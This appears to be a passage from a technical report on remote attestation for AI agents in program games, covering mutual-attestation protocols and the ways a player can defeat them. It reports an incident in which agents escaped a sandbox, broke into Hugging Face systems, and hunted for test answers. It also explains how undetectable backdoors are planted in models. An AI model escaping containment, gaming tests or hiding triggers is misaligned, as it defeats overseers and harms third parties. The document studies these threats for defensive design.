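Unreliable checks raise the required penalty further. Suppose a check detects a false move half the time and wrongly flags an honest player 1% of the time. Deviating then raises Bob's chance of a penalty by only 0.05 × 0.49, so the penalty must be about 82 to deter one deviation. An honest player would lose about 0.04 per move on average to false accusations.

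Bob must not know which moves Alice will check, or he could deviate in the others. *INTELLECT-2* relies on this uncertainty, along with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Alice should choose her sample only after Bob has committed to his moves and inputs. If the game has a single important move, she can check that move, and any penalty above 2 is enough if the check is reliable.

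Checking a sample of the computation within one reply is less useful to her. Under the default settings of Song's proof system, a provider can replace just under half the tokens of every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and a provider could still change one decisive word at the end of a long reply, since one word is far less than 10% of the tokens.

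### What the verifier needs

To replay a move exactly, Alice needs the weights, the full input and the random seed. As Song points out, customers of a closed model never have these. If Bob wants to keep his policy secret, he could give everything to an auditor whom both players trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes instead that, for proprietary models, the client recompute selected blocks of layers inside a TEE and compare the results with values the provider recorded. That could keep the weights from Alice, but it makes her rely on trusted hardware again. The private parts of the input, such as the system prompt and stored memory, need the same protection.

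The evidence also arrives after the move, so somebody must be able to make Bob pay, for example from a deposit. A stranger may be unwilling to deposit 40 for a game in which cooperation earns him 3.

Whoever holds Bob's deposit also needs grounds for taking it. If the program gives identical results on every machine, the holder can settle a dispute by recomputing the one step in question. If honest runs can differ, the two sides may argue about whether a margin is too large or a chat template is out of date, and the holder has to decide how much doubt to allow before taking the money.

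## How two attested programs condition their moves on each other

In a program game, Alice's agent has to check Bob's evidence itself before choosing its move. Quotes suit this well because they arrive before the move and take milliseconds to check. Suppose Alice and Bob each run CliqueBot in an enclave neither can tamper with, and the game accepts a move only if it is signed with the key in that player's quote.

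### A protocol for two copies of CliqueBot

1. Each enclave generates a key pair, obtains a quote about itself, and reads its own measurement from it.
2. The enclaves exchange public keys and fresh nonces.
3. Each enclave sends a new quote whose data field holds a hash of both public keys and the nonce it received.
4. Each enclave checks the other's signature, certificates, firmware version, debug setting, keys and nonce. It rejects a quote for its own key.
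5. If every check succeeds and the measurement equals its own, the enclave signs "cooperate". If a check fails, or no quote arrives within a minute, it signs "defect".

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) also describes mutual attestation as two independent checks, one in each direction. The table shows what Bob can gain by departing from the protocol.

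| What Bob does | What happens | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Runs another program in his enclave | The measurements differ, so Alice's copy defects | 1 at most |
| Loads CliqueBot in debug mode and alters it | The debug check fails, so Alice's copy defects | 1 at most |
| Replays an old quote | The nonce is wrong, so Alice's copy defects | 1 at most |
| Sends Alice's own quote back to her | The key check fails, so Alice's copy defects | 1 at most |
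| Relays a quote from a CliqueBot on another machine | Only that CliqueBot can sign the move, and it cooperates | 3 |
| Keeps Alice's quote from reaching his enclave | Alice's copy cooperates, while his times out and defects | 5 |

Bob can carry out the last deviation without breaking any hardware or changing any code. He controls his server's network connection, so he can let his enclave's quote out and block Alice's.

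Adding confirmation messages doesn't fix this. Suppose each copy cooperates only after the other confirms that it has accepted the quote. Bob can deliver his copy's confirmation and block Alice's. However many confirmations the protocol adds, one message is always last, and its sender must choose a move without knowing whether that message arrived.

A referee can solve the problem by setting both moves together. Each enclave sends the referee a signed offer to cooperate. If both offers arrive before the deadline, the referee records mutual cooperation. Otherwise, it records mutual defection. Bob can then choose only between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and a payoff of 1 for mutual defection.

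Without a referee, the players can limit the damage from a cut connection by splitting the game into 100 rounds, each with a hundredth of the original payoffs. The copies cooperate until a message fails to arrive. If Bob cuts the connection, he gains 0.02 in that round and loses 0.02 in every later one, so he gains overall only if he cuts it in the last round.

### Who attests first, and who reveals first

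If Alice sends her quote first, Bob can look at her measurement before he decides what to load. This doesn't help him if she is running CliqueBot, because his best reply is to run CliqueBot too. If her program always cooperates, he will load one that always defects.

Going first can also be an advantage. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies irrevocable commitments that may depend on what other players commit to. An agent that makes such a commitment first can extract concessions. For example, Bob could attest to a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Alice's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If Alice accepts, she averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is better than the 1 she would get by refusing. Bob averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, more than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation.

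The players can remove both advantages by exchanging commitments to their measurements before sending quotes. Bob could still leave after seeing Alice's quote and return under another name with a different program. Alice would also have revealed something about her machine to a stranger. Mihalcea (2026) warns in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that evidence can contain details specific enough to track a device across services.

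The parties to a standing agreement also need to know when a commitment ends. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that an owner can bind to a set of rules for a fixed period, on condition that the other party does the same. Each party would renew well before the period ends, so a failure to renew would give the other advance warning.

Two CliqueBots can move in either order because neither uses the other's move as an input. If a program could react to the other's move, both can commit to their moves before revealing them. The rules must then specify what happens if one program never reveals its move.

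Suppose the rules count a missing move as a defection by the player who withheld it. Both programs commit to cooperate, and Alice's program opens its commitment. Bob then blocks his program from opening its own, so he is counted as defecting against a cooperator and earns 5. Counting a missing move as mutual defection, as in an interrupted coin toss, removes this gain.

The same rule would fail in Kalai and colleagues' game, where a shared lottery selects the one player who fights. The loser of the lottery gets 0, but he would get 2 if a missing move meant that both players fight, so he would block his message. A missing move should instead count as giving way. The loser then still gets 0 if he blocks his message, and withholding a move lowers the winner's payoff by 10.

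Enclaves offer another defense, because Bob's enclave can hide the lottery result from him until the game is over. He then has to decide whether to cut the connection without knowing whether he has won. Even under the bad rule, cutting it gives him 2, while playing on gives him an average of 5. But the messages must have the same length and timing whatever the result, or he could infer it from the traffic.

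A blockchain program can act as referee by collecting the moves, but the operators who order the transactions sometimes profit from seeing them early. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) uses cases of such profit-taking to illustrate security problems that cooperative AI could face.

### Why two different programs can't contain each other's hash

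Alice and Bob may need different programs, for example because one is a buyer and the other a seller. If each program simply contained the measurement of the other, the two measurements would have to satisfy

- m_A = H(code A | m_B)
- m_B = H(code B | m_A)

Alice needs m_B to compute m_A, and Bob needs m_A to compute m_B. Guessing is hopeless, because if they guess m_A, use it to compute m_B, and then use m_B to compute m_A, the result matches the guess with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

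One solution is to put both roles into one program. Each copy compares the other's measurement with its own, as CliqueBot does, and the quote's data field records which role the copy plays. Imamura points out that the measurement alone doesn't show that a copy keeps to its recorded role, so Alice has to check the code to confirm that it does. Both players also need the same type of hardware, since Intel and AMD processors compute different measurements for the same software.

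The players could instead keep the measurements outside the measured code. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP each have a field that the host fills in at launch, which appears in the quote but doesn't affect the code's measurement. Bob can put the hash of a list of accepted programs there. Decent, a platform Imamura describes, uses a similar list. A program accepts another only if the other is on its list and has an identical list. If Bob adds a defecting program to his list, the lists differ and Alice's program defects.

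A third party can also sign the list. According to Imamura, programs in Apache Teaclave, a platform for SGX, contain only the public keys of trusted auditors and load the signed measurements later. A guide to Amazon's Nitro Enclaves proposes a similar service in which a set number of authorized signers must approve each measurement.

Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, avoid the circle by using the fact that the hardware computes a measurement piece by piece. Let s_A and s_B be the intermediate hashes after the hardware has processed all of each program's own code. The developers put both values into a table T and attach the same table to the end of each program. In simplified form, the measurements are

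- m_A = H(s_A | T)
- m_B = H(s_B | T)

Alice's program has T in its own memory, so it can compute m_B. This isn't circular, because neither s_A nor s_B depends on T. For a group of 85 enclaves, the method added 62 kilobytes to each enclave, and deriving a measurement took about 22 microseconds. *Cerisier* (2026) models the protocol for two enclaves that attest each other, using a formal logic for reasoning about attested programs.

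Imamura embeds source code instead of partial hashes. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 implies that a program can always reconstruct its own source, and an extension covers groups of programs that refer to one another. Each program carries a shared block of data from which it can rebuild every member's exact source, much as some short programs print their own text, and then compute the other members' measurements.

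| Method | Whom Alice must trust besides the hardware maker | What happens when one program changes |
|---|---|---|
| One program with several roles | Nobody | Every player installs the new program |
| List in a launch field | Nobody, if she checks every entry | Every player installs the new list |
| List signed by auditors | The auditors | The auditors sign another measurement |
| Shared table of partial hashes | Nobody, if she has read the code behind each entry | The developers rebuild the whole group |
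| Embedded source code | Nobody | The developers rebuild every program that refers to the changed one, directly or through others |

Shared tables and embedded source require the developers to cooperate before anyone plays. Two strangers online would need a common program, an agreed list, or a way to read each other's code when they meet.

### What updates do to cooperation

Exact matching is as strict for measurements as it is for program text. A new compiler version or a security patch usually changes the measurement, even if the program behaves the same way. In a protected virtual machine, patches to the operating system and its libraries usually change it too.

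Suppose a patch comes out every month, and Alice and Bob each install it on a random day of the month. After a fraction t of the month, each has installed it with probability t, so their versions match with probability t² + (1 − t)², which averages 2/3 over the month. In the other third of their games, the programs defect because their versions differ, even though they would behave alike, and each player's average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.33. A principal who postpones the patch to keep cooperating leaves the enclave open to attack.

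An IETF draft on attested connections notes that an AI agent's model, tools and prompt template can change independently of the program, and usually change more often than the platform beneath it.

An allowlist can include both the old and the new version of a program, but if the list is inside the program, the developers of version 1.0 could not have listed version 1.1 in advance. If 1.1 lists 1.0 and cooperates with it, 1.1 gets a payoff of 0, because 1.0 defects against programs that aren't on its list. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, caution that a list should include only programs that would cooperate back. The list therefore has to be stored outside the measured code, and both players have to switch to the new list together.

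Lists of acceptable measurements also grow quickly. If an agent has six components with three acceptable versions of each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, each with its own measurement. Where the hardware provides a log of separate hashes, as TDX can, Alice can check each component individually and needs only 18 entries. Somebody still has to test whether the versions work safely together and remove versions with known flaws.

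Each entry also adds risk, because if a careless or bribed auditor approves a program that defects, anyone can run it and take 5 from each opponent who uses the list. Barasz and colleagues call such lists brittle and opaque, because people decide in advance which programs may cooperate and the programs can't compute this themselves.

Alice could avoid most of the upkeep by accepting any program that a particular developer has signed. SGX supports this by including a hash of the developer's public key in each quote. Chen and Zhang reject this option when users and developers are separate parties, because the user would have to trust everything the developer signs. Duclaux and colleagues examine a program that has only a probability for each program it might face, and cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be a cooperative one. An opponent can exploit this program if the probabilities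 are misleading. For example, even if 95% of the developer's programs cooperate, Bob can choose one that doesn't.

### Strategies that need the other program's code

Like the proof-searching program that Duclaux and colleagues study, Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, and it doesn't need a list. Its proofs use standard axioms of arithmetic. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, whenever the axioms prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", they also prove the statement itself.

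If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true. The axioms prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they also prove that both cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, and Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. A patch that doesn't change a program's logic therefore need not end cooperation.

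PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but it defects against a program that always cooperates and gets a payoff of 5. Alice can't work out from a hash what Bob's program would do against some third program, so she needs the code.

Bob therefore has to send his source code, and Alice's enclave has to confirm that this source produces the measurement in his quote. Imamura tested this step with two Nitro Enclaves that each rebuilt the other's program. Rebuilding and measuring took just under 7 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for hashing the source. These programs did almost nothing else, so a realistic agent would take longer to rebuild. An attestable build would let Alice skip the rebuilding.

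Alice's program could also run Bob's to see what it does, but if each runs the other, the simulations never end. A program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019 avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its move. If that probability is 10%, a chain of simulations between two such programs is 10 programs long on average. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 5 when Oesterheld's cooperates immediately and 1 when it copies the defection. The average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, which is less than the defector would get by cooperating.

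Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical than searching for proofs. They also show that Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players, and that simulation-based programs can't support everything Tennenholtz's can unless the players share a source of random numbers. Two enclaves could create such a source by joint coin tossing before the game.

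Attestation can let a program detect that it is being simulated. The hardware signs quotes only for a program running in its own enclave, so a simulated copy of Bob's program can't get one. Bob could write a program that asks for a quote, cooperates if the request fails, and defects if it succeeds. Alice should therefore insist that he split his program in two. An outer part handles the quotes, and an inner part receives only the opponent's code and some random numbers and returns a move. She can then simulate the inner part and read the outer part to confirm that it passes on the move unchanged.

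### Inspecting private code and releasing only a verdict

If Bob doesn't want Alice to see his code, a separate enclave can inspect it for her:

1. Alice and Bob agree on an inspection program, read its source, and compute its measurement.
2. They load it into an enclave on a machine that neither controls, and each checks its quote.
3. Bob sends his code to the enclave through an encrypted channel.
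4. The inspection program computes the measurement of Bob's code and tests whether the code has the agreed property.
5. It signs a verdict of "yes" or "no" together with the measurement, and then deletes the code.
6. Alice's agent cooperates if the verdict is "yes" and the quote from Bob's playing enclave has the same measurement.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to audit AI systems when both the model and the tests are secret. Each participant verifies the enclave for itself, and the data goes in only if every measurement matches. According to the paper, untrusted code inside an enclave could copy the data out, so the inspection program must not give Bob's code any way to send messages.

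The inspection can be simple. In *Confidential Attestation* (2020), an untrusted compiler adds security checks to a private program, and a small verifier inside the enclave confirms that the checks are present and correct. The checks slowed the program by at most 23%, but they enforced rules about handling data, which are much easier to state than a rule about cooperating. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work in which enclaves attest to a model's measured performance, fairness or safety with much less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs.

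As with repeated similarity tests, the players should limit the number of questions, because each verdict reveals a little more about Bob's policy.

The inspection enclave could also run both agents and announce the result. It would then serve as Tennenholtz's shared computer, and Bob would have no messages between the agents to intercept. Whoever hosts the machine could still stop the game, so it would be better to choose a host with no stake in the outcome.

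### What current standards for agents check

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard that lets agents find and assess each other on blockchains such as Ethereum. It defines registries for identity, reputation and validation. In the validation registry, Bob names a validator and publishes a hash of the data to check. The validator might rerun the job or check a proof or an attestation quote.

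In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later version of the text, the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100, which it may update. The registry records the answer but doesn't test it, so a score of 100 is only as reliable as the validator Bob picked. According to the text, the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity or change its registration file, so Alice can't assume that an agent with a familiar identity still runs the same program.

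The validation part is also unfinished. Alchemy, which sells blockchain tools, reports that the official deployment includes only the identity and reputation registries. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a version of the software for another blockchain, describes the validation specification as still under discussion with TEE developers.

Several IETF proposals concern the evidence itself. In *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, Damodaran (2026) proposes that an agent prove it runs an authorized model and policy, for example by showing that the hash of its configuration matches an enrolled value. According to the draft, the protocol doesn't detect whether the weights were replaced or fine-tuned after enrollment, or whether malicious prompts changed the agent's behavior. Alice would therefore also need a fresh measurement of the weights.

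The IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* defines standard fields for the integrity of a model's parameters, the origin of its training data, and limits on the data it may use. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) ties signed records of an agent's later actions to evidence from the hardware.

Mihalcea's draft, from an IETF working group, comes closest to what two players need. It calls for evidence that is fresh and tied to the connection, and for new evidence before an agent does something important, such as making a payment. But it only sets requirements for a future protocol.

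*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a research system that measures an agent's code, models, adapters (small add-ons to the weights) and inputs, and puts the results into one report. According to the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), Omega's agents include their attested identity in messages, so others can check it before working with them. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP enclaves attest to each other. Alice and Bob could use such systems to exchange evidence, but they would have to write the rule for cooperating themselves. Mihalcea's draft explicitly excludes policies for judging evidence.

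## Why known code does not settle behavior in the game

Alice may have good reason to trust Bob's evidence and still be wrong about his move. A quote identifies the program his enclave loaded, but the move also depends on what the program reads.

### One program with two settings

The programmers of a new version of CliqueBot want to see how opponents respond to a defection, so they add a setting called MODE and then forget to remove it. The program now does the following:

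1. Read MODE from the host.
2. Exchange quotes with the other player and run the usual checks.
3. If a check fails or the measurements differ, sign "defect".
4. If MODE equals 1, sign "defect".
5. Otherwise, sign "cooperate".

Alice and Bob both install this version. Alice leaves MODE at 0, and Bob sets it to 1. The measurement covers the instruction that reads MODE but not the value of MODE, so both quotes contain the same measurement and both copies pass the match test. Alice's copy signs "cooperate" and Bob's signs "defect", which gives him 5 and her 0. His move is valid because the genuine program signed it.

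In the original program game, identical programs receive identical inputs. A program on a server also reads settings, files and messages, and Bob controls most of them.

Auditors have found a similar flaw in a real product. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe, in the system that lets WhatsApp summarize messages with AI. After the hardware had taken the measurement, the enclave loaded files containing environment variables, which are named values a program receives when it starts. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into a program. An insider at Meta could have used it to run hostile code inside the enclave while the attestation still looked valid. Reading the program's source wouldn't have revealed this, because Linux handles LD_PRELOAD before the program's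 own code runs. The host could also have given the virtual machine a false description of its hardware, including invented devices with access to protected memory. Meta fixed both flaws before launch.

Trail of Bits recommends that an enclave either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. In the example, the program could add MODE to its quote's data field, which would become H(public key | nonce | MODE). Alice's copy would recompute this hash with its own MODE value, 0, find a mismatch, and defect. Alternatively, the program could refuse settings from the host. Gramine, a tool that runs ordinary programs in SGX enclaves, blocks the host's environment variables by default, according to its *Manifest syntax* documentation. The page calls command-line arguments from the host "insecure in almost all cases".

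A language model's prompt is also a setting. NCC Group (2025), which also assessed the WhatsApp service, describes a public log that holds hashes of the model's prompts alongside the enclave images. Alice should ask for a hash of every input that can affect the move to be logged in the same way, as in the manifest for a whole agent.

### Inputs that have to differ

But she can't require all the inputs to be equal. Each copy reads the other's public key and nonce, and in most games it also has its own role, private information and random numbers. If the match test covered all of these, no two copies would match.

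Suppose the programmers remove MODE but add this line: "If my public key is a smaller number than the other player's, sign 'defect'." The measurement now covers everything except the keys. One of the two copies will still defect, and Bob can influence which one. He can't choose his enclave's key, but he can restart the enclave to get a new one. If he generates 1,000 keys and uses the smallest, it will be smaller than Alice's with probability 1,000/1,001.

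Alice can require hashes of the inputs that stay fixed, such as prompts and settings. Both enclaves can sign the same record of inputs the players should share, such as the history of the game, and the players can draw random numbers jointly. For the remaining inputs, Alice needs to know how the move depends on them. She can see from CliqueBot's code that the keys matter only for the checks. If the policy is a neural network, she would need to know that no private input turns cooperation into defection.

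### Text, scripts and data that arrive later

Changing the prompt can have a very large effect on a model's behavior. For its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers use, instead of a lighter research setup. An attestation quote that covered only the weights would have been the same in both cases.

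Hashing the system prompt beforehand doesn't cover text the agent reads while it works. In the Hugging Face incident, agents left notes for one another on a shared server, and OpenAI lists these messages among the reasons the models departed from their task. Bob could likewise put an instruction to defect in his agent's memory or on a web page it will visit. Alice can require the enclave to record everything the agent reads and sign a hash of the record along with the move. This prevents Bob from hiding the web page later, but Alice still has to work out what effect it had.

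Scripts cause the same problem in ordinary software. One example in Gramine's documentation starts the Python interpreter, a program that runs other programs. If the measurement covers the interpreter but not the script, Alice learns that Bob is running Python, but not whether his script cooperates or defects. The documentation of Graphene, Gramine's predecessor, distinguishes "trusted files", which the software hashes, from "allowed files", which it loads without hashing. The documentation warns developers not to allow files that contain code. A language model resembles an interpreter because a few sentences of text can determine what it does.

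The host can also give the enclave false data about the outside world. Suppose Alice and Bob draw water from the same reservoir, and both run a program that takes little when the level is low and more when it is high. The level is low, but Bob's host sends his enclave a reading that shows the reservoir is full. His program follows its rule and takes more, while Alice's takes little. A sensor that signs its readings would prevent this if both enclaves used the same reading and the signature covered the time. If the signature didn't cover the time, Bob could supply a genuine reading from last spring. Programs that rely on market prices need the same protection.

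A program can also change after Alice has checked it, a problem security engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use. It may download an extension or retrain its own weights, or a bug may let an attacker overwrite part of its memory. In one of Gramine's SGX modes, the program can both write to and execute all the memory it allocates while running, so an attacker who finds such a bug could put new instructions there. On SGX, a fresh quote just before the move wouldn't reveal any of these changes. Starting a new enclave for each game removes anything that earlier inputs left behind, but it also erases what the agent has stored about past opponents.

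Finally, other software may filter what the model produces. OpenAI's products can use a second model to review risky actions before they happen, so customers see the combined behavior of both models. If Bob's filter runs outside the enclave, it can't change a signed move, and if it withholds one, the rules for missing moves apply. If the filter runs inside, Alice has to include it in what she measures and tests.

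### No general test of what programs do

If Alice had Bob's code and all its inputs, she could try to work out whether it will cooperate. This is easy for CliqueBot, but no method works for every program.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

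No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it cooperates against CliqueBot. Suppose Alice had a checker that could. She could take any program Q and write a new program P that runs Q, ignores the result, and then cooperates. P cooperates exactly when Q eventually stops, so Alice could use the checker to find out whether any given program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

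Rice's theorem leaves Alice several options. A checker may answer "don't know" for some programs and be right about the rest. FairBot works this way, since it defects whenever it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the rules give each program a minute to answer, she can find out what it does on any single input by running it for that long. A neural network that processes a fixed amount of text always stops, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and in principle she could try every input. But with 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, far too many to try. An agent that can call tools and keep working indefinitely is closer to the general case the theorem covers.

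### What OpenAI did not foresee about its own agents

The Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can fail badly to predict what its own models will do, even when it has the weights, the training records and the models' written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a research prototype and its model GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents escaped the environment on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, looking for answers to their test questions. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on July 19. It describes the agents' actions as unintended.

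Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On June 27, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test but decided not to stop it. So some of the failure was organizational. But the warnings came from watching the agents act, and Alice can't watch Bob's agent before a first meeting. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training, where it was sometimes rewarded.

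The case is weaker evidence about an agent that only has to choose between two moves. These agents worked for long periods with powerful tools, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The tasks also made cheating more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from that group. Still, Bob may be trying to deceive someone, which OpenAI was not.

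### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly changing its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. The proofs cover two settings, which differ in how much the tester can see.

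In the *black-box* setting, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Bob takes any classifier and adds a check that treats part of the input as a message and part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid under his key, the classifier gives the output he wants. Otherwise, it behaves as before. An agent built this way could cooperate in every test Alice devises and defect when the input contains Bob's signature. The theorem applies to every training procedure if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even with the full description of the model, Alice couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but she might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

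In the *white-box* setting, the tester also has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, a September 2026 paper, has since turned one of the white-box constructions into working code.

This guarantee is stronger, as the 2026 paper points out, because a white-box tester can run every black-box test and also inspect the model. But it covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. In the main example, each hidden unit multiplies the input by its random weights and takes the cosine of the result. Bob draws the weights so that adding his secret key to the input shifts the value inside every cosine by about half a turn. This shift reverses the sign of every cosine, which flips the classifier's answer.

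The trick would be obvious with only one input number. If the weights were 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, measured in turns, adding 1 to the input would shift every unit by a half turn plus some number of whole turns. With hundreds of input numbers, telling Bob's weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, on which much modern cryptography relies. Because Bob tampers only with the random numbers, he could prove that he ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and still have a backdoor, unless Alice helped to draw those numbers.

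Later papers extend the result to other networks, each under certain conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models that have undergone *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that nobody can understand it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers common types of image classifiers.

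| Result | Models covered | Undetectable to | Main assumption | What the key does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient testers who see only outputs | One-way functions exist | Changes the output for any input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random first weights | Efficient testers who see everything | Lattice problems or sparse PCA, a statistical problem, are hard | Changes the output for any input |
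| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Obfuscated networks and language models | Efficient testers who see everything | Strong obfuscation is possible | Changes the output |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input | All testers, up to a small error | None for undetectability | Finds different inputs with nearly the same output |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Efficient testers who see all the weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Sends an image to a chosen class |

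None of these results gives Bob a provably undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model whose weights Alice can read. The obfuscation result comes closest, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical, and Alice could refuse to play against an obfuscated model. Their own backdoor is less useful to Bob because it makes the network treat two different inputs alike but doesn't let him choose the output. They also report that in the 2022 lattice construction, people without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as effective as Bob's, so Alice has to worry about others manipulating the agent too.

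Choudhary and colleagues tested their method on three types of classifier. The trigger worked more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small images. Across all their tests, accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Their proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. If Bob claims to run a published model, a hash still reveals any change, so the result matters when he trained the model himself and Alice has no original to compare it with.

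To use a backdoor, Bob must also be able to influence an input after the policy is fixed, so that he can insert his trigger. Two small counts are too short to hold a signature, but a free-text message or the results of a web search have enough room for one.

Alice can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it if the correct answers follow a known pattern, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose the correct answer is 3x modulo 101 and Alice wants it for x = 20. She draws a random number, say 64, asks the model about 84 and 64, and subtracts the answers. She gets 50 − 91, which is 60 modulo 101, the correct answer for 20. Each question on its own is random, so Bob's trigger almost never reaches the model. But there is no such pattern for when an agent should cooperate unless the players agree on a rule, and then they could run the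 rule instead. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that even against randomly chosen triggers, an efficient defense is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

### Certified properties

Bob could attest that his program has a property Alice cares about, instead of identifying the exact program. This is called *property-based attestation*, which dates back at least to a 2004 workshop paper cited in *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022). As *PAL\*M* (2026) describes it, the verifier receives a measurement from the hardware and gets from a trusted authority the values that correspond to the property. Different programs and patched versions can then pass, as they can with a list of measurements that auditors sign.

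The authority still has to establish that the property holds. *Laminator* (2024) uses SGX to attest facts about a model's training and outputs, and relies on outside certifiers as well as the chip maker. *PAL\*M* extends the approach to large generative models, so size is not the main obstacle. But a certifier can confirm which data Bob used far more easily than whether his model will cooperate with strangers.

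### Recording the path through the program

*Control-flow attestation* reports which instructions a program executed, as well as which program was loaded. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version for small embedded devices. Each time the program jumps from one block of instructions to another, trusted software adds the jump to a running hash. The verifier compares the final hash with those of the permitted paths. If an attacker exploited a bug to make CliqueBot jump straight to "defect" after a successful match, the final hash would not match any of them.

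This kind of attestation catches a hijacked program but not a bad input. *Remote Attestation* (2021) gives the example of a door lock that receives an order to open from a compromised controller. The lock follows a legitimate path, so its report looks normal. Some schemes also detect attacks that change only a program's data, according to *ReCFA* (2021). *HPCCFA* (2026) notes that this kind of attestation reveals a deviation without preventing it. The game therefore has to check the report before it counts the move.

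The method has mostly handled small programs. Abera and colleagues evaluated their version on one real embedded application. A program with 40 independent two-way branches has about a trillion possible paths, too many to list. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) explains that most recent systems therefore send the whole record of jumps instead of a hash. Alice would learn little from even a full record of a neural network's run, because a standard network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications whether it cooperates or defects.

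### Attested test results

Alice could settle for evidence of how the policy behaved in tests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system for this in *Attestable Audits*. Like the arrangement in *Double Blind Evals*, it keeps both the model and the tests secret inside an enclave, which signs the score together with hashes of both. When somebody uses the model later, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one, then signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

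Signing each reply this way is useful in a game because it ties the test result to the model that makes the move. Keeping the tests secret also stops Bob from training his agent to pass them.

The researchers tested the system on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reduced to 4 bits per weight, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. The enclave ran on a CPU and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, and protected GPUs should be much cheaper.

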